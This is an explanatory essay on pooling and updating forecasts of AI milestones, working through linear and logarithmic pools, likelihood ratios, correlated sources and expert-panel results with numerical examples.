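Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is one source's probability and each w is that source's weight. The formula suits models that start from different assumptions, because a model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right.

For the judgement forecasts it used a logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric average of odds:

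odds = (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))^w₂ × …

P = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose a company's statement implies a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2028, a model of research automation gives 35% and an expert panel gives 10%. The weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, respectively.

- Linear pool: 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%
- Logarithmic pool: 1^0.2 × 0.538^0.4 × 0.111^0.4 ≈ 0.324, and 0.324 ÷ 1.324 ≈ 24%

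The two results are close because none of the three probabilities is extreme. If the panel gave 1% instead of 10%, the linear pool would fall only to 24%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 11%. A source that gives 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, whatever the other sources give. That is reasonable if there are excellent grounds for the 0%, but a model can produce a tiny probability just because it omits something. The linear pool is therefore the safer default for combining models with company statements.

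Epoch AI warned that its results for models depended even more on the pooling method than on the weights. The method matters less for 2050, at least, since a logarithmic pool of the five models gives 24% instead of 29%.

### Leaving room for unknown errors

If the sources' weights add up to 1, the combined forecast assigns no probability to all of them being wrong. Lifland and colleagues dealt with this in their August 2026 update by adjusting the model's weighted mixture of three methods for what they thought it omitted.

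Halstead's adjustment, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, works out the same as adding one more source to a linear pool. He could have kept the model at a weight of 0.8 and given the other 0.2 to a much slower forecast, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Stating the adjustment this way makes it easier to question. Someone who accepts the same slower forecast but thinks the model has a 40% chance of being badly wrong should lower their estimate to a 50% chance by 2030.

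Lifland has made such adjustments before. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, his instinct was to move the date to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment in August because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that its authors' overall views are only partly based on their modelling, so a reader who takes one of their medians and then adjusts it for unknown errors may be making the same correction twice.

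### Treating a company statement as evidence

Instead of giving a company's date a weight, a reader can ask how surprising the statement is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the milestone is coming ÷ chance of the statement if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving on time, which is odds of 0.25, and a company then says that it will. Suppose also that the company would say this with a probability of 0.9 if the milestone were coming on time, and 0.6 if it weren't, because an early date helps to raise money and sincere people can be wrong. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, which is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the reader's odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.375, so the reader's forecast rises only to about 27%.

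The company's silence would change the forecast more than a statement would. Under the same assumptions, the chance of no statement is 0.1 if the milestone is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence would lower the forecast to 6%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors reasoned similarly in April 2026. They gave little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon, since many other researchers disagreed, but thought that if nobody at the companies expected the automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason for doubt.

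An independent measurement can change the forecast much more than the company's statement does. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a high reading if the milestone is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A high reading then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 20% forecast to 50%. Including the company's statement, with its likelihood ratio of 1.5, gives odds of 0.25 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.5, or 60%, provided the test doesn't depend on the company's beliefs.

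METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest real case, but it is not fully independent. Lorica reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The team also used Anthropic's own employee surveys. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about it.

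Such doubts quickly reduce the likelihood ratio. If there is a 50% chance that the test was uninformative and would have given a high reading half the time regardless, the two probabilities become 65% and 35%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.9, and the forecast rises from 20% to 32% instead of 50%.

Mowshowitz thinks people shouldn't have needed METR's findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Whether he is right depends on how likely the companies were to say the same things if they weren't true. Someone who puts that probability at 0.2 instead of 0.6 gets a likelihood ratio of 4.5 from the statements alone, which raises a prior of 20% to 53%. That person would have mostly expected METR's findings and should have changed their estimate little in response. Someone who distrusts the companies had good reason to wait for METR's findings before updating.

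Other measurements could lower the forecast again. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which he converts to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. He calculates that if Anthropic's researchers were really working seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of them than its best models. OpenAI's question used an older AI as the baseline, so the 1.3 figure leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, but the survey is still some evidence against a very large effect. A reader who gives the survey a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and METR's assessment a ratio of 4 gets a combined ratio of 2 and a forecast of 33%.

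### Counting shared evidence once

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the sources' errors are independent. After METR's report, several well-known commentators moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest reason for changing their forecast. Someone who has already updated on METR's report learns little more about its subject from each of these people's views, though some of these people may have noticed something in the report that others missed.

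A rough correction uses the effective number of sources:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In this formula, n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If three independent methods each give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of an early date, the combined ratio is 8, which moves a forecast from 20% to 67%. If r is 0.7, the three methods count as only 1.25 independent ones, so the combined ratio is 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4 and the forecast moves from 20% to 37%.

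Nobody has measured r for the methods behind AI forecasts, so 0.7 is a guess. The exact value matters less than not setting r to zero, because even r = 0.3 lowers the forecast from 67% to 48%.

Pooling the forecasts is simpler if each group of related sources gets one weight, which is then divided among the sources in it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts would share one weight because they use the same model. Anthropic's submission, its blog post and Amodei's essay would share another.

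### Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys and panels include people who neither work for an AI company nor build models of AI timelines. Their dates are mostly later than those given by company employees or modelers.

AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in AI, ran the largest recent survey in 2023. Respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. Other respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, gave a 50% date of 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year difference suggests that many answers depended on the wording. AI Impacts also asked some people for the probability by a given year and others for the year in which the probability would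 reach a given level.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel repeatedly, which shows how forecasts change over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys, which cover computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the newest figures on AGI, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters is 2047.

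The experts' median of 2050 is conditional and excludes 20% of the probability. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057.

The event is also defined so that it comes later than powerful AI. The AI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel must then agree that these conditions have been met. Anthropic could therefore have powerful AI inside the company for some time before the panel's question resolved.

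Experts' answers to another question on the same survey suggest an earlier transformation. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. If the Industrial Revolution counts as a technology of the millennium, these add up to about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, well above the experts' 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. Some of them must expect AI to transform society without meeting the AGI definition, or doubt that the panel will agree in time.

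The panel has been too cautious about near-term abilities. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 3.1 hours to 8 hours in about five months.

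Panelists change their forecasts, but slowly. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%, under a different definition. The new figures imply about 40% by 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years and that no group's forecasts seemed especially reliable.

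Poor questions are another weakness. The pseudonymous blogger titotal noticed that one survey question, which readers took to be about the chance of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, really asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description. An answer of 23% for rapid progress could mean that the respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, or that they feel sure progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. titotal suspects that many respondents misread the question. The institute has since changed how it describes the results, but maintains that the problem doesn't affect its main findings.

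Some forecasters give earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median respondent to a 2025 survey expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. The respondents chose to take a survey about AI progress, so they probably take short timelines more seriously than most experts do.

AI systems could soon form their own forecasting panel. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this carries over to unusual questions, and the arrival of transformative AI is a very unusual one. AI forecasters built on the same underlying model would also share its errors, so together they should count as one source or a little more.

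### Different weights for different milestones

A single set of weights for every forecast would waste what each source does best. The weights below are illustrative starting points:

| Milestone | Companies | Compute and research models | Growth models | Panels and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering milestone inside a company, within a year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Automated AI researcher, one to three years away | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
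| Top-expert-dominating AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Economic transformation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

The reasons to trust companies on near-term engineering milestones are their private information and their record over the past 18 months. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The companies' forecasts still need correcting before they are combined with others. By Todd's rule of thumb, a capability that a company expects in six months should be treated as arriving in 6 to 18 months.

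A company's good record on short-range forecasts is a reason to trust its next short-range forecast, but only a weak reason to trust its date for powerful AI. When Epoch AI compared people's forecasts for 2025 with the results, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did only slightly better than those who expected it by then, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work.

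Growth models deserve most of the weight on economy-wide effects because they include the slow tasks and the investment that come between a capability and its effect on output. Their record so far supports this weighting only weakly, because almost everybody else also predicted little effect on GDP by now. Their forecasts also differ, largely because they make different assumptions about how fast AI will take over tasks, which depends partly on capability.

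For that reason it is often better to chain the sources than to pool them. Companies, research models and panels supply the chance that the capability arrives, and growth models supply the chance that the economy responds in time. As an illustration, suppose top-expert-dominating AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032. If it does, growth has a 40% chance of reaching 10% a year by 2040, and otherwise a 5% chance:

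0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

If new evidence raises the chance of the capability from 60% to 80%, the chance of fast growth rises only to 33%.

Tadepalli's objection to the November forecasts fits the same structure, because METR's evidence raises the first probability in the chain (a superhuman AI researcher) but not the second (a quick step from there to top-expert-dominating AI).

### Updating the forecast

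It helps to write down the likelihoods before the evidence arrives. METR (2025) did something like this by asking experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, first unconditionally and then supposing that AI had gained certain research abilities. Experts thought this acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical even then, so the two groups now know that this evidence would not resolve their disagreement.

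Writing down both outcomes also guards against updating in only one direction, which Tadepalli suspects many people did in November. In the earlier example, a high reading raises the forecast from 20% to 50%, so a low reading has to reduce it to 6%. The chance of a high reading is 32%, and the two possible results average out to the starting point:

0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 6% ≈ 20%

Anyone who would have shrugged off a low reading was not entitled to the full 30-point rise.

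Time passing without a milestone arriving is also evidence. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and it hasn't arrived by the end of June, the chance that it will still arrive that year falls to 25 ÷ 75, or 33%.

The weights should change when a milestone's date passes. In a linear pool, each source's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to the outcome. In the illustrative example, the company, the model and the panel began with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If top-expert-dominating AI arrives by the end of 2028, the weights become 0.36, 0.50 and 0.14. If it doesn't, they become 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50. A single result shifts the weights substantially but doesn't eliminate any source. The new weights should apply mainly to similar milestones forecast about as far ahead.

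### Checking whether the weights matter

The weights are guesses, so the last step is to vary them and see how much the combined forecast changes. The table shows the results for the same example, in which the three sources give 50%, 35% and 10%.

| Weights (company, model, panel) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 23% | 20% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 28% | 24% |
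| One third each | 32% | 28% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 33% | 31% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 36% | 33% |

The inputs also need to be varied. If the company's wording implies 25% instead of 50%, the original weights give 23% with the linear pool and 21% with the logarithmic one. Both are almost the same as the result of ignoring the company altogether, so interpreting "we expect" differently can change the combined forecast as much as trusting the company less.

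Across all these choices, the combined probability stays between 19% and 36%. A safety measure worth taking at a 10% chance is therefore worth taking under every set of weights, so that decision needs no further argument about them. The decision to make an investment that pays off only above 30% does depend on the weights, so the investor has reason to spend more time on the evidence behind them.
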